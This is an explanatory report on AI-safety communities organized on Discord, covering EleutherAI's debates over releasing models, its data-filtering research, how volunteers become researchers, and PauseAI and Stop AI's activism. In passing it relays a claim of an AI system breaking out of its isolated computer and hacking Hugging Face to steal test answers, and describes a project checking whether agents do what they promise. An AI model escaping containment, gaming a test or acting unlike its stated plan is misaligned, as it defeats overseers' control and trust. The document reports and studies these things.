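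The researchers also tried to confuse the models about biology by adding false texts on the subject to the training data, but this often raised the filtered models' scores instead. They suspect that even false texts helped the models guess the answers. Other teams had found that filtering out toxic text could make models more vulnerable to some attacks. O'Brien and colleagues propose that filtering works for precise facts, which appear in few documents, but not for general tendencies such as rudeness or obedience. Their models were too weak to show how well the method would work on the most capable systems.

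The project departed somewhat from the volunteer model of 2020. Stella Biderman had the original idea, but all ten authors listed EleutherAI or the UK government's AI Security Institute as an affiliation. EleutherAI has continued in this direction and now runs a program on safer training for open models with FAR.AI, a safety research organization.

### The argument over publishing models

People objected to EleutherAI's plans on safety grounds from early on, and EleutherAI responded in 2021 with *Why Release a Large Language Model*. Its main argument was that some important safety research requires access to a large model and its weights. Some abilities appear only in larger models, and researchers can't study a model's internal workings through a service that returns only text. GPT-3 had existed for a while without causing a catastrophe, so EleutherAI thought models of that size were a safe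 place to start before more dangerous ones arrived.

EleutherAI added in its anniversary post that companies have reason to play down the risks of their products and to discourage people from probing them. Biderman later said in a statement on Senator Chuck Schumer's website that keeping GPT-3 private had held back research on its capabilities, limitations and biases.

Later research mostly supports the claim about access, since outsiders could not have run the Pythia experiments through a company's text API. The finding about common and rare facts also supports the idea that some behavior appears only above a certain model size. But Pythia and Deep Ignorance both used models smaller than GPT-NeoX-20B, and benefited more from open data and careful comparisons than from size. This weakens the case for always releasing the largest model a group can build.

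The evidence on companies' openness about risk is mixed. In 2025 Google, Anthropic and OpenAI all warned publicly that their models might be reaching dangerous levels of ability in areas such as biology. But O'Brien and colleagues looked at companies that said they filtered their training data and found that none had explained exactly what they removed, how much, or how they checked the result. Deep Ignorance gave other developers a method they could inspect and copy.

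Critics also argue that open releases speed up the AI race by giving more groups a model to build on, which adds competitors and may leave less time for safety work. EleutherAI replied that more than 99 percent of the damage from GPT-3 was done when OpenAI published its paper, because the paper showed that a simple method worked if somebody spent enough money. EleutherAI also listed six large models that other organizations had already built. Members added that their own models were too far behind the leading ones to advance the state of the art.

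EleutherAI used "99 percent" to mean "nearly all," not as a calculated figure. The broader prediction held up, since many other organizations were releasing large models by early 2023. EleutherAI's own releases may have encouraged them, however, so this does not settle whether EleutherAI contributed to the trend. One outside estimate is that if the code for training GPT-3 had been published in advance, EleutherAI would have finished GPT-NeoX-20B about two months earlier, while Meta would have finished its own 175-billion-parameter model only two weeks earlier. If that is right, openness helps small groups catch up more than it helps rich companies move ahead.

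The argument that open models are far behind closed ones is now a weaker defense of open models in general. O'Brien and colleagues put the gap at only six to twelve months in 2025.

Nobody can take back a published model. EleutherAI does not dispute this, and O'Brien and colleagues open their paper with a passage from the *International AI Safety Report* saying so. In 2021 EleutherAI argued that trying to keep the technology from bad actors was futile, because the most dangerous 1 percent of them would do more than 99 percent of the harm and could pay for their own models. It also compared language models to Photoshop, arguing that society had learned to live with faked pictures without banning the software and could do the same with faked text.

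That answer works better for propaganda than for biological weapons. In 2025, Anthropic said it could not rule out that one of its models would significantly help people with only basic scientific training obtain or make such weapons. Someone like that may not be able to build a large model, but can download one. Deep Ignorance is a partial concession to the critics, because it still released its models but tried to make them less useful to people who might misuse them.

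EleutherAI set limits on what it would publish. In a 2021 post, it ruled out releasing a model with a quadrillion parameters, more than 5,000 times the size of GPT-3, because nobody could know what such a system might do. This limit was so high that it never affected a decision. Around 2023 the group adopted a more useful rule, under which it would take on a project only if its leaders believed the work would not, on balance, increase existential risk from AI. They promised to check this even for alignment research, which can also make systems more capable. The project also had to interest the people who would work on it, and be either neglected elsewhere or especially suited to EleutherAI.

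The rule gives the group a reason to stop, but the people applying it are judging their own projects. EleutherAI set no threshold and named no outside reviewer. The later evidence supports its claim that open models help outsiders do safety research, but doesn't show whether that benefit outweighs the help these models give to competitors and malicious users.

### Dangerous findings in public channels

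Members of a public server may discover something harmful, such as a way to make models more dangerous, and discuss it where anyone can read it. This risk exists even if no model weights are released. Phang and colleagues acknowledged that EleutherAI could review its major releases, but relied on a norm of sharing information responsibly in conversation.

Gao's 2021 post shows one member applying that norm. He considered whether writing about scaling would encourage people to build larger models, and decided that the GPT-3 paper had already made the idea public. Leahy has said that while he led EleutherAI, the group delayed or withheld several discoveries because they might be dangerous. Since those discoveries stayed private, outsiders can't judge how well the group chose. Deep Ignorance released its models and code but withheld the documents that its filter had removed.

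Ideas discussed in a public-by-default channel are harder to withhold than a model. A team can finish a model, discuss the risks and decide not to upload it, but people in the channel may have read an idea before anyone asks whether it is dangerous. Leahy said that Conjecture was stricter than EleutherAI and had security measures that a volunteer-run open-source community could not have managed.

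### Leahy's path from open models to a ban

In 2019, before EleutherAI existed, Leahy built his own version of GPT-2 as a student. He did not publish it, because people at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies risks from advanced AI, persuaded him that releasing it would set a bad precedent. A year later he helped start a project to publish a version of GPT-3. In VentureBeat's *Meet the people trying to replicate and open source OpenAI's GPT-3*, he argued that models like it would become cheap and common whatever EleutherAI did. He thought the group could be most useful by letting academics and others with little money study them.

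Connor Leahy co-founded Conjecture in March 2022 to work on alignment. In a farewell that EleutherAI published a year later, he wrote that AI was advancing rapidly and that "the alignment problem is still far from being solved." He stopped running EleutherAI but joined the board of its new institute. The podcast Clearer Thinking described the change as a move from volunteer, open-source work to full-time, closed-source work. Conjecture still ran a Discord server, as EleutherAI had, where the public could watch it test its tools.

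Leahy has denied that starting Conjecture meant a deep change in his beliefs. He said that EleutherAI under his leadership had never favored releasing everything, only particular models in particular situations, and would not have released one that advanced the state of the art. His actions in March 2023 fit that account. The institute announced him as a board member, and he signed an open letter asking AI companies to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. EleutherAI's largest model was weaker than GPT-3, so the pause would not have affected it.

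Over the next few years he put more of his effort into politics. At the time of the first international AI Safety Summit in November 2023, he warned that if people built systems more capable than humans and failed to control them, "the future belongs to them, not us." He was also working with the campaign group ControlAI. In March 2026 he announced that Conjecture was ending and that he would become ControlAI's US director. ControlAI's *Superintelligent AI* calls for a ban on developing such systems, to prevent human extinction.

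In an August 2026 interview with Tee Ashby, *AI Whistleblower WARNS They Are Not Telling You What's Coming* (Ashby, 2026), Leahy said he rejects the race to build superintelligence because it is "not a weapon or tool - it's an adversary." He argued that the first country to build it would be destroyed by it, and so would gain nothing from winning. He pointed to an OpenAI test in which an AI system struggled with a problem, broke out of its isolated computer and hacked Hugging Face to steal the answers.

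His views on which models are safe to publish may have changed as little as he says, but he seems to have become more confident that governments can hold the technology back. In 2021 EleutherAI argued that little could stop well-funded organizations from building models like GPT-3. ControlAI's campaign depends on stopping such organizations, though from building something far more powerful.

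## Do these servers turn newcomers into researchers?

Connor Leahy was one of several people whose careers changed on EleutherAI's server. Some arrived as spectators and went on to write papers, find research jobs or help run the organization, and others left to start their own groups. Nobody has published figures on how often this happens. Most of the stories come from members who stayed, and the best numbers come from a short mentoring program that selected its participants.

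### From spectator to researcher

Phang and colleagues wrote that beginners had become core contributors or project leaders within weeks, but they didn't name any. Most members whose paths are documented took longer, and most could already program.

Shivanshu Purohit, one of the spectators who later worked on GPT-NeoX-20B, first heard of EleutherAI in August 2020. In July 2021, EleutherAI published members' recollections of its first year. Purohit was by then a machine-learning engineer, and he said friends from the server had helped him find his first stable job. By March 2023 he was helping to run the new institute.

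Mohammad Aflah Khan came to EleutherAI's Discord server through GitHub. He was an undergraduate in Delhi when he saw a tweet announcing the Pythia models, which he needed for another project. He told EleutherAI in an interview that he then found a request on Pythia's GitHub page for help with measuring bias, and answered it. He liked the server, where researchers whose papers he admired were "just hanging out", and joined more projects. He co-wrote the Pythia paper with 12 others and later took a research job at the Max Planck Institute for Software Systems. But he might well have found a research job without Discord, because he had worked in a university laboratory since his second semester and had completed Google Summer of Code, which places newcomers in open-source software projects.

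Seon Gunness, who has no formal education after high school, is a better test of the claim. Gunness wrote a long guide to research servers, *On open science research labs on discord and getting more* (2025). During the 2025 Summer of Open AI Research, EleutherAI's mentoring program, Gunness also built a website that lists such servers, and a year later was one of the program's organizers. This shows that someone without a degree can gain a responsible position, though so far more in organizing than in research. Gunness also expected to publish a paper on attacking AI systems to find their weaknesses.

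Other members already had technical skills when they joined. Janko Prester, a front-end engineer, got onto projects because machine-learning engineers hated JavaScript but needed it. Wes Brown knew high-performance computing and networking when he came across EleutherAI's models while looking for storytelling software. He helped set up the network for training GPT-NeoX-20B, and told EleutherAI that the work had moved his career into machine-learning infrastructure.

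The server was sometimes only one step toward a research career, even for people who did good research through EleutherAI. Kyle O'Brien, a co-author of Pythia and the first author of Deep Ignorance, had worked at Microsoft. O'Brien (2025) called a summer fellowship at ERA, a program in Cambridge, England, his "gateway" to full-time safety research.

These cases support a narrower claim than Phang and colleagues made. People who can already program, or have another skill a project lacks, can use a server to get into AI research without the usual degree. There is much less evidence about people who start without such skills.

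### Groups that grew out of the server, or beside it

Members also turned channels into organizations. In January 2021 Phil Wang and Eric Alcaide started rebuilding AlphaFold2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. Their channel attracted biologists and chemists, and by June the group was big enough to need its own server, which became OpenBioML, where biologists and open-source AI developers met. Wang and Alcaide had not finished their version by July. A separate project, OpenFold, later retrained AlphaFold2 with some help from EleutherAI.

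CarperAI also started as a channel and outgrew it. Louis Castricato had been studying how models can learn from people's preferences, and in 2022 he noticed that nobody was building open tools for the method OpenAI used to make its models follow instructions. In this method, people compare a model's answers, and developers use those judgments to train it further. By early 2023, CarperAI had 13 full-time workers and more than 40 volunteers, and had released two major software libraries. Tanishq Abraham left EleutherAI to start MedARC, which applies large models to medicine.

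LAION, the dataset group, developed alongside EleutherAI. In early 2023, EleutherAI credited it with two enormous image datasets and with supporting DALL-E Mini, a well-known image generator. The descriptions of all four groups date from that time, so they show that the groups got started but not how long they lasted. Gunness says many research servers are now dead, and most of those never really took off.

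The departures nearly ended EleutherAI. After GPT-NeoX-20B came out in February 2022, leaders left for other jobs. Stability AI hired most of the members who knew how to build image generators, and OpenAI hired Leo Gao and GPT-J's builder, Ben Wang. By EleutherAI's account, people wanted to be where the activity was, so each departure encouraged more, and those who remained sometimes wondered if the group was over. Stella Biderman concluded that EleutherAI was teaching people skills worth hundreds of thousands of dollars a year and then asking them to work for free.

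To fix this, she put research back where visitors could watch it, opening a channel for Pythia and persuading two established researchers to run projects on the server. She also helped contributors find money to work part-time. The plan worked, and by early 2023 nearly a dozen people were writing papers on interpretability. But the underlying problem is hard to avoid, because a server that succeeds in training researchers will lose many of them to employers, leaving newcomers with fewer people to learn from. Gunness thinks this is still happening on AI servers, and that the people who replaced the early researchers are less skilled.

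### A small core and a summer program

EleutherAI's *Building the Global Research Community* reports that the server now has more than 200 monthly active members, that there are more than 150 community researchers, and that the institute has distributed over $1 million to community projects. It does not define "active." If the server still has the 20,000 or more accounts it had in early 2023, about 1 percent of them are active in a given month. The 15 paid staff and the dozen or so regular volunteers and outside collaborators are only a small part of that 1 percent.

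In its early days, EleutherAI welcomed people "of all backgrounds and experience levels" in *Get Involved* and told them to join the server and pick a project. It now asks people who want to learn about AI research mainly to observe. Beginners still offered to help, but nobody had a way to put them to work. After discussing this in the #off-topic channel in 2025, members decided to organize a summer program.

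The first Summer of Open AI Research took place online in August 2025, with no budget. (The "Open AI" in the name means research done in the open, not the company.) Researchers from EleutherAI and elsewhere proposed 12 projects. The organizers expected about 100 applications and received more than 500 in two weeks. In a May 2026 retrospective, EleutherAI reported what happened next:

| Stage | Number |
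|---|---|
| Applications | More than 500 |
| People accepted | 142 |
| Participants still active at the end | 99 |
| Projects that continued past the first week | 10 of 12 |
| Papers accepted at workshops by May 2026 | At least 4 |

About 70 percent of the participants finished, which surprised the organizers, who expected a lower rate the next year. Some teams kept working for months afterward, and most of the participants involved in the papers had never published before. Workshops are smaller meetings attached to big conferences and usually accept shorter or less finished work, so these are realistic first papers. The four papers have 27 authors, some of whom were probably mentors. Even if all 27 were participants, they would be 19 percent of the people accepted and about 5 percent of applicants. More papers were under review.

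Participants also told EleutherAI that the program had helped them find jobs or get into fellowships. One went straight to MATS, a selective program that pairs new AI safety researchers with mentors. He thought he would have looked like a "physicist bandwagoning to AI" without the summer. EleutherAI chose which testimonials to publish and did not say how many of the 99 found jobs.

EleutherAI's *Summer of Open AI Research* lists 16 projects for the five-week 2026 program, with estimated workloads of 6 to 30 hours a week. In one project, participants tested whether an AI agent that promises to follow a rule does follow it. They built mock tools for tasks such as placing orders and emailing suppliers, then compared what the agent said it would do with what it did.

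Anyone could apply, and a central goal was to give people outside universities their first experience of research. But the organizers chose applicants for their ability to contribute, and nearly all the projects asked for experience with Python, the main programming language of AI research. The mentors' limits left room for at most 71 people across the 16 projects, half as many as EleutherAI accepted in 2025. The program offers a way into research for people without experience in it, but only for a few dozen programmers a year.

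### Two other servers

The Mechanistic Interpretability server had a similar purpose from the start. Its founder announced it in 2023, in *Creating a Discord server for Mechanistic Interpretability Projects*, as a place for people who had failed to get into AI Safety Camp, where volunteers do research in teams. The camp had too few projects, and 46 applicants had made the same one their first choice. The founder believed anyone with basic computer-science skills could probably learn the rest along the way. When somebody asked why these people could not use EleutherAI's server, the answer was that it did not suit small projects or beginners' questions.

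Three years later the server had more than 3,000 members, but its two organizers wrote on Manifund, a site where people seek project funding, that it had "never been very active" for its size. They asked for between $500 and $180,000 to run more projects, hackathons and reading groups. They admitted that the money might not help, because people might still not use the server, or the wrong people might come. Alignment Ecosystem Development's *In-person AI safety communities*, which also lists online groups, rates the same server "very active." The organizers know the server better, but they had a reason to stress the problem because they were asking for money to fix it.

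The server did lead to some work. One of its organizers has run research projects, hackathons and a reading group there, and has published papers in the field. But it didn't fix the shortage of people able to propose and lead a project, which the founder had noticed in 2023, and opening another server wouldn't fix it either. Gunness thinks a team needs at least one skilled person in charge, or its members don't know what to do.

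Volunteers on Rob Miles's server need different skills. Miles makes YouTube videos about AI safety, and volunteers who gathered around his channel built AISafety.info, a website that answers questions about it. They also built Stampy, a chatbot that draws on a collection of alignment writing. Someone who writes clearly can help with the site even if they can't train a model. According to *Volunteer projects* (2026), a list that Alignment Ecosystem Development updated in March, the site needed people to suggest changes to its articles. A program meant for daily use on the server needed a new developer to take it over. EleutherAI had the same trouble when volunteers left.

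The volunteers' website is useful even if none of them ever becomes a researcher. A server can also be worth joining for other reasons. According to Phang and colleagues, many members of EleutherAI's server never join a project but still answer questions and make suggestions.

### The people who left without a word

In 2021 Horace He, an AI researcher who had worked on the Pile, wrote that many people offered to help EleutherAI, and that "the people who stick around" shared only an interest in AI research. He was praising the group for ignoring credentials. But the people who left may have been just as interested and had less free time, weaker English or no programming experience. Readers can't tell if they hear only from those who stayed. This problem, called survivorship bias, affects nearly all the success stories from research servers.

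Gunness describes several ways newcomers disappear. Some look at the projects, decide they are all too difficult and leave, although a week of effort might have been enough. Others feel like impostors and never ask for help, or find the number of channels overwhelming. Many never post at all. Members abandon most projects early, and people new to research often don't expect that 100 hours of work can produce no results. Gunness writes that research servers are still too new for anyone to know who tried this path and failed. Of eight people who had privately messaged Gunness for help, one got help co-writing a paper.

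The odds also depend on who is counted. Suppose 100 people have gone from EleutherAI's server into research careers. That would be half a percent of 20,000 registered members, most of whom probably never meant to do research. If 500 people had seriously tried, it would be 20 percent. The published stories would look the same whether 500 people had tried or 20,000.

A second problem is that people who succeeded might have done so without the server. To solve both problems, a server would have to ask everyone who joined in a certain period about their education, programming experience and goals when they arrived. It would then contact them all again after two or three years, including those who had left, and record who had posted, joined a project, finished it, published a paper or found paid research work. Discord can show when an account joined, but people who leave may be impossible to reach,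 and many members use pseudonyms because they don't want anyone to follow their careers.

The summer program could do this more easily because it has a list of applicants, including more than 350 whom EleutherAI turned away in 2025. EleutherAI could compare those who just missed a place with those who just got one. A lottery among qualified applicants would be an even fairer test, though it would take several years to include enough people.

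MATS already reports on everyone it admits. *MATS Summer 2023 Retrospective* (Rocket, Gil and colleagues, 2023) describes a group of 60 participants with 15 mentors. Of the participants, 88 percent had at least a bachelor's degree and 13 percent had a doctorate. MATS can describe the whole group because it selected every member, but that selection also makes its results weak evidence about the chances of a self-taught person who joins a Discord server through an invitation link.

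### What AI agents leave for volunteers to do

In 2020 a newcomer could earn co-authorship of the Pile by writing programs to download and clean text. AI agents can now write such programs, so a project leader has less reason to give the job to a stranger and wait a month. Gunness has noticed a related change on GitHub, where projects often set aside easy tasks for beginners. AI can do the simplest ones, so many of the rest require a week or two of reading the code first, which may scare beginners away.

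Experienced researchers have also changed how they work. O'Brien, who is now building a safety laboratory called Geodesic Research, says he and his colleagues spend about an hour writing a very detailed plan for Anthropic's model Claude Fable and set up many checks on its work. He reports a significant gain and compares the change to an engineer's promotion to manager. His managers at Microsoft had mostly done the engineers' job before supervising it. A newcomer who starts by supervising agents lacks that practice and may not recognize a bad result.

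AI also makes it easier to learn. Gunness advises beginners to rebuild recent papers with a model's help, asking it to explain every choice in the code, and thinks a motivated person could be ready to do research within a year. But some people come to the servers because a chatbot has persuaded them that they have made a great discovery. Gunness warns that experts go elsewhere when too many inexperienced people join a server, which would leave serious beginners without teachers.

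The 2026 summer projects suggest what mentors still want from people. One required applicants to be comfortable producing high-quality work with AI coding assistants. In another, participants wrote reasoning problems in three versions, one with a misleading hint, and sorted a model's answers by type of mistake. An astronomy team planned to have people select a test set by hand. These tasks depend more on judgment than on how much code a volunteer can write. The program has led to at least three workshop papers, and on two of them the people listed first are not among the project's mentors. Beginners were therefore still getting credit for research in 2026, although author lists don't show how much of the work they did themselves.

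## How do PauseAI and other activist groups use Discord?

Research servers struggle to find work for people who can't program, but PauseAI has less trouble because a campaign also needs people to write letters, edit videos and hand out flyers. It uses its Discord server mainly to welcome these people and coordinate their work, while much of the campaigning happens by email, in local chat groups and on the street. Most of the details here come from PauseAI's own web pages and fundraising posts, though journalists have covered its protests and its break with the founders of Stop AI, a more radical group.

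### From one founder to a federation

Joep Meindertsma founded PauseAI in Utrecht, the Netherlands, in May 2023. PauseAI says he put his job on hold because he could no longer ignore the existential risks from AI. *Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026) traces the group's name to the March 2023 open letter that asked AI companies to pause for six months. The Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit that published the letter, is now PauseAI's largest funder.

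Meindertsma built PauseAI through a Discord server. He and the first members held weekly calls, and volunteers then started groups in their own countries, often with their own calls and servers. A handful of people came to the first protest, outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels. A year later, the group coordinated protests in thirteen countries before an AI summit in Seoul.

By October 2024, PauseAI listed 16 volunteer teams for jobs such as lobbying, press, software and fundraising. Each had a leader, regular meetings and a role on the server. One team moderated the server and decided which channels it needed. Ten people led all 16 teams, and Meindertsma and Felix De Simone led three each, so PauseAI depended on a small core, much as EleutherAI did. PauseAI has since said that each team also has a Discord channel, a shared Google Drive folder and a document that sets out its duties.

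PauseAI encourages members to use public channels rather than direct messages and to open online meetings to everyone, so that others can help and see what the group is doing. The policy resembles EleutherAI's public-by-default rule. But it was harder to tell who was in charge, because the leadership team had about twenty members and a different mix of them came to each meeting.

PauseAI changed this after new leaders took over in December 2025, with Maxime Fournes as chief executive. A small paid team now runs the international organization, and senior volunteers advise it. The new leaders also moved decisions from Discord to Notion, an online workspace for documents and databases. Their rule is that "if it is not written down, it does not exist," meaning that a decision doesn't count until somebody records it where others will look for it.

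National groups run most of their own work, but they must accept PauseAI's mission, public positions and code of conduct. They use its name under a license that the international organization can revoke. In mid-2026, the organization was still trying to gain control of the web domains and social media accounts that national groups depend on.

### What happens to a new volunteer

PauseAI uses social media, podcasts and press coverage to send people to its website, where every page directs them to a sign-up form. On the form, they enter where they live and how they could help. PauseAI counts anyone who fills it in as a member. PauseAI then invites them to the Discord server, where most of the collaboration happens.

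The sign-up also triggers an automatic message to the onboarding team. A volunteer from that team writes to the newcomer by email or Discord and offers a one-on-one call. On the call, the volunteer suggests helping a local group, starting a new one or joining an international team. In early 2026, PauseAI also ran a group welcome call every two weeks.

A newcomer who chooses a team contacts its leader and signs a volunteer agreement. Most of the jobs PauseAI advertised in early 2026 took 2 to 5 hours a week for three months. They included welcoming new members, writing newsletters, editing videos and asking podcast hosts to interview PauseAI's leaders. Even for the software team, PauseAI said people could learn the skills as they went. Those with less time could share posts for five minutes or hand out flyers for an hour.

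PauseAI has a team that finds work for newcomers all year, while EleutherAI does this mainly through its summer program. PauseAI's beginner tasks also need less supervision, because a badly made flyer does less harm than a bug in a training run.

One volunteer described going through these steps in about two months. He was a software developer who cared about AI risk but did not think he could work in safety research. In January 2026, he watched a talk Connor Leahy had given at PauseAI's first training conference, joined the Discord server and went to online meetups. In February he traveled to the second conference, in Brussels, where he first met people in person who shared his fears. By March he had quit his job to volunteer full-time. He told this story in a reply supporting PauseAI's funding appeal, so it isn't a typical case.

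The meeting in Brussels may have mattered more than the server. In the same appeal, PauseAI cited the sociologist Doug McAdam's study of Freedom Summer, a dangerous civil rights campaign in Mississippi in 1964. All the applicants believed in the cause. Those who went differed from those who withdrew mainly in having friends who were also taking part and in having organized before. If the same is true of AI protests, a server full of strangers is useful for finding sympathetic people but less useful for getting them to do something difficult.

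### Why the membership figures disagree

PauseAI has published several figures for its size, each of which counts something different.

| Date | Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Probably early 2024 | More than 1,000 | People who had "joined PauseAI" |
| 2024 | About 100 a day | Messages on the Discord server |
| Undated, around 2024 | More than 1,500 | People on the Discord server |
| September 2025 | More than 600 | "Members" |
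| September 2025 | 13 | Countries with a chapter |
| Mid-2026 | About 200 a month | Applications to volunteer |
| Mid-2026 | More than 15 | National groups |
| May 2023 to mid-2026 | Less than $600,000 | PauseAI's total budget, without PauseAI US |

PauseAI's figure of 1,500 includes everyone on the server, whether or not they volunteer. PauseAI's *Legal information* gives a measure of activity, 100 messages a day, but a few people could have written most of them. If both figures describe the same period, the server had one message a day for every fifteen people on it.

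PauseAI counted more than 1,000 people who had joined by about early 2024, but only 600 members in September 2025. It doesn't explain whether many people had left or it had adopted a narrower definition of membership.

The number of national groups is also a poor measure of the movement's size because the groups vary so much. PauseAI France has more than a hundred paying members and its own paid staff. Elsewhere, local groups have sometimes collapsed because one or two volunteers became busy or moved away. The 200 monthly applications measure interest, and PauseAI admitted that across the federation people were arriving faster than it could take them in. None of these figures shows how many people do regular work.

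### From a workshop to a politician's inbox

By 2024, De Simone had become organizing director of PauseAI US, which is separate from PauseAI. That year, he held regular workshops on the PauseAI US Discord server where anyone could get help writing to politicians. He timed them to events such as the hearings on SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers of the largest AI models to take safety precautions. Participants emailed and called members of the state Assembly and Senate. PauseAI US (2024) did not report how many messages they sent. The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

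In 2025, PauseAI UK campaigned against Google DeepMind, which PauseAI accused of breaking the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, voluntary promises that AI developers had made in 2024. In June, more than 50 people came to London for PauseCon, PauseAI's first training conference. That month PauseAI also protested outside Google DeepMind's office, in what it called the largest AI safety protest up to then.

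The campaigners then asked politicians to sign an open letter to Demis Hassabis, the company's chief executive. Sixty British politicians signed, and *Time* covered the letter. According to PauseAI, the article revealed that Google DeepMind had not let the UK's AI Security Institute test its model Gemini 2.5 Pro before release. A couple of months later, Google gave the institute early access to the next major version, Gemini 3 Pro.

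PauseAI presents this sequence as notable but does not claim credit for it. The pressure may have worked, but Google could have had its own reasons for cooperating with the institute. Discord's contribution is also unclear. The published account begins with the protest, and the public steps took place in the street, in letters and in the press. The server probably helped organizers find volunteers and prepare, but they could have done both on another platform.

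By 2026 PauseAI supporters could write to their representatives without a workshop, using a tool called Activoice. It lets them send a personalized email in under a minute, and each national group chooses which politicians to target. Twelve groups used it in a joint campaign before India's AI summit in February 2026, and supporters sent thousands of emails to representatives in fourteen countries. This was the first time PauseAI could count how many people had taken part in a campaign. PauseAI considered the campaign a successful test of the tool, but did not report that any government had changed its position.

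Local organizers often leave Discord almost entirely. PauseAI tells them to set up a chat group on whichever app is popular in their area, such as WhatsApp, Telegram or Signal, and post the invitation link in the #local-communities channel on Discord. Moderators copy the link to PauseAI's website. These groups use the server mostly as a directory, which partly addresses a member's complaint that Discord would put off the average uncle.

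| Task | On Discord | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Welcoming newcomers | Invitation to the server, direct messages | Web form, email, calls |
| Running an international team | Team channel | Online meetings, Google Drive |
| Making formal decisions | No longer the place for them | Notion |
| Running a local group | Link to the group's own chat | WhatsApp, Telegram, Signal, meetings in person |
| Lobbying | Writing workshops on PauseAI US's server | Email, phone calls, meetings with politicians |
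| Protesting | Planning and recruiting | The protest itself, press releases |

### PauseAI US

PauseAI US, led by executive director Holly Elmore, has been a separate legal organization since January 2024. Like PauseAI, it wants an international treaty to pause the most advanced AI development, but it has its own staff, budget and Discord server. On the server, members can socialize, discuss AI safety and get help running a local group.

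The American group focuses more on direct lobbying. De Simone moved to Washington in August 2024 and had spoken to 16 congressional offices by November, many of which had never heard of the idea that people might lose control of AI. He planned to speak to more than 50 others over the following six months. In April 2025 PauseAI US advertised for volunteers with some knowledge of AI policy to lead local groups for 5 to 10 hours a week. By mid-2026 the group's top priority was getting volunteers to meet congressional offices in their home districts, according to a staff member.

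Paid staff make this work more expensive. In late 2024 PauseAI US expected to spend about $300,000 a year, nearly all of it on salaries. PauseAI's international organization, which covers many more countries, has averaged less than $200,000 a year. Both have depended on a few donors. When PauseAI US asked for $150,000 to keep going until mid-2025, one reader of the appeal gave $90,000. In mid-2026 PauseAI expected to run out of money in October, but then received a donation that it thought would fund another two months.

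In April 2026, reporters asked Elmore about a man who had posted on PauseAI's server and was accused of attacking the home of OpenAI's chief executive. She emphasized that the two groups were separate and told Goldman that the man had posted on the public, global server, not in the American group's organizing channels.

The two groups have separate servers and bank accounts, but their reputations are still linked. They were closer at first. PauseAI says that Elmore once led its international protest team and that De Simone led four of its other teams. A critic raised this history after PauseAI published its 2026 funding appeal, which described PauseAI US only as a distinct entity with a different leadership and approach. He objected to Elmore's personal attacks on X against people in AI safety, including him, and said he would not fund PauseAI either while it shared a name with her group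 and played down their past. A PauseAI US employee defended her for telling people that it is wrong to work at AI companies. PauseAI promised a fuller account of the relationship.

### Stop AI and the argument over breaking the law

Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter founded Stop AI in 2024. They had met through PauseAI and, according to UnHerd's *Inside the AI resistance* (2026), bonded over civil resistance and direct action, which PauseAI does not allow. The new group grew out of an informal "No AGI" hashtag on social media, as Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI* explains. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means a system that can match people at most intellectual work.)

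Reichstadter had led PauseAI's Mass Mobilization team, which helped people start local groups and ran the meetings where their organizers exchanged ideas. He also had a long record of civil disobedience, including climbing a Washington bridge in 2022 to protest the Supreme Court's abortion ruling. Elmore told Goldman, "I kicked them out," and said the founders had wanted civil disobedience that would involve breaking the law.

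Their new group, Stop AI, soon put this into practice. In February 2025, police arrested Reichstadter and two other protesters who had blocked the doors of OpenAI's offices. The group demanded that the US government shut down OpenAI and permanently ban the development of AGI. Its organizing was also more local than PauseAI's. In 2025 it advertised meetings in bars every Wednesday and Sunday evening, according to *Overview of recent international demonstrations against AI*. Stop AI also has a public online forum, but its blockades require people who can get to San Francisco.

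People who want a pause disagree about whether disruptive protests help. *Explaining the joke*, a post on LessWrong, noted that PauseAI does not endorse disruptive civil disobedience, but set out the argument that a protest succeeds if onlookers support the cause, even if they can't stand the group's methods. A commenter replied that those onlookers may have supported the cause already and may now support it less, and cited research finding that extreme tactics reduce popular support.

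Elsewhere on the site, a defender of disruption answered that protests like these are meant to stir people who already sympathize but do nothing. People who dislike the methods may join a more moderate group with the same goal, which social scientists call a radical flank effect, and the few who admire the methods may join the radicals. PauseAI US applies a version of this argument to itself, saying that its demand for a full pause makes other groups' milder proposals look reasonable to Congress. It does not extend the argument to breaking the law.

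PauseAI also draws the line there because it wants politicians to see its supporters as ordinary voters. Its 2026 appeal uses movement strategist Bill Moyer's distinction between "rebels", who force an issue onto the agenda through defiance, and "change agents", who organize the public. PauseAI places itself in the second group and uses protests to show how many people care. It thought an association with illegal or violent factions could be catastrophic for its legitimacy.

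The line is less clear when a protest harms only the protester. In September 2025 Reichstadter went on hunger strike outside Anthropic's offices, and two other men did the same outside Google DeepMind's. PauseAI said it was not behind the strikes but had "a huge amount of respect" for people willing to do uncomfortable things to warn the public.

Stop AI says it also removed both of its founders in 2025. That year, callers told police that Kirchner had threatened to kill people at OpenAI. Five people now lead the group jointly and say they are committed to nonviolence.

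### Has the organizing changed policy?

PauseAI believes that many politicians privately agree with it but won't act until voters push them. Its best evidence comes from a conference it held at the European Parliament in February 2026, where Saskia Bricmont, a member of the Parliament, agreed with the group's position but asked for more public support. In Australia, a politician's staff told a volunteer that no constituent had ever raised AI with them, although polls showed widespread concern. These cases support the claim that politicians hear little from the public about AI, but they don't show that politicians would back a treaty if they heard more.

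The largest victory PauseAI claims a part in came in 2025, when the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from President Trump's budget bill. PauseAI wrote that its volunteers "and others" had contacted their senators. One small group is unlikely to have decided a vote with so large a margin, and opposition to the ban was much broader than support for a pause.

There is evidence that politicians and academics will listen to PauseAI, though this has not yet led to a change in law. PauseAI Germany has briefed more than 40 members of the federal parliament, and 152 professors signed its statement calling for limits on dangerous AI. Eight members of the European Parliament attended the Brussels conference. One of them, Brando Benifei, suggested extending the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI to restrict development once models pass certain capability thresholds.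 A volunteer in Tasmania, Australia, was offered a meeting after writing one letter.

PauseAI's sample plan for local organizers suggests targets of ten newspaper articles or letters, 50 phone calls and 50 letters to Congress. These targets are sensible for volunteers, but they make it easy to mistake effort for success, because a group could meet all of them without changing any politician's mind. To measure its effect, a group would have to record politicians' views before and after contacting them, and compare them with the views of similar politicians whom nobody contacted.

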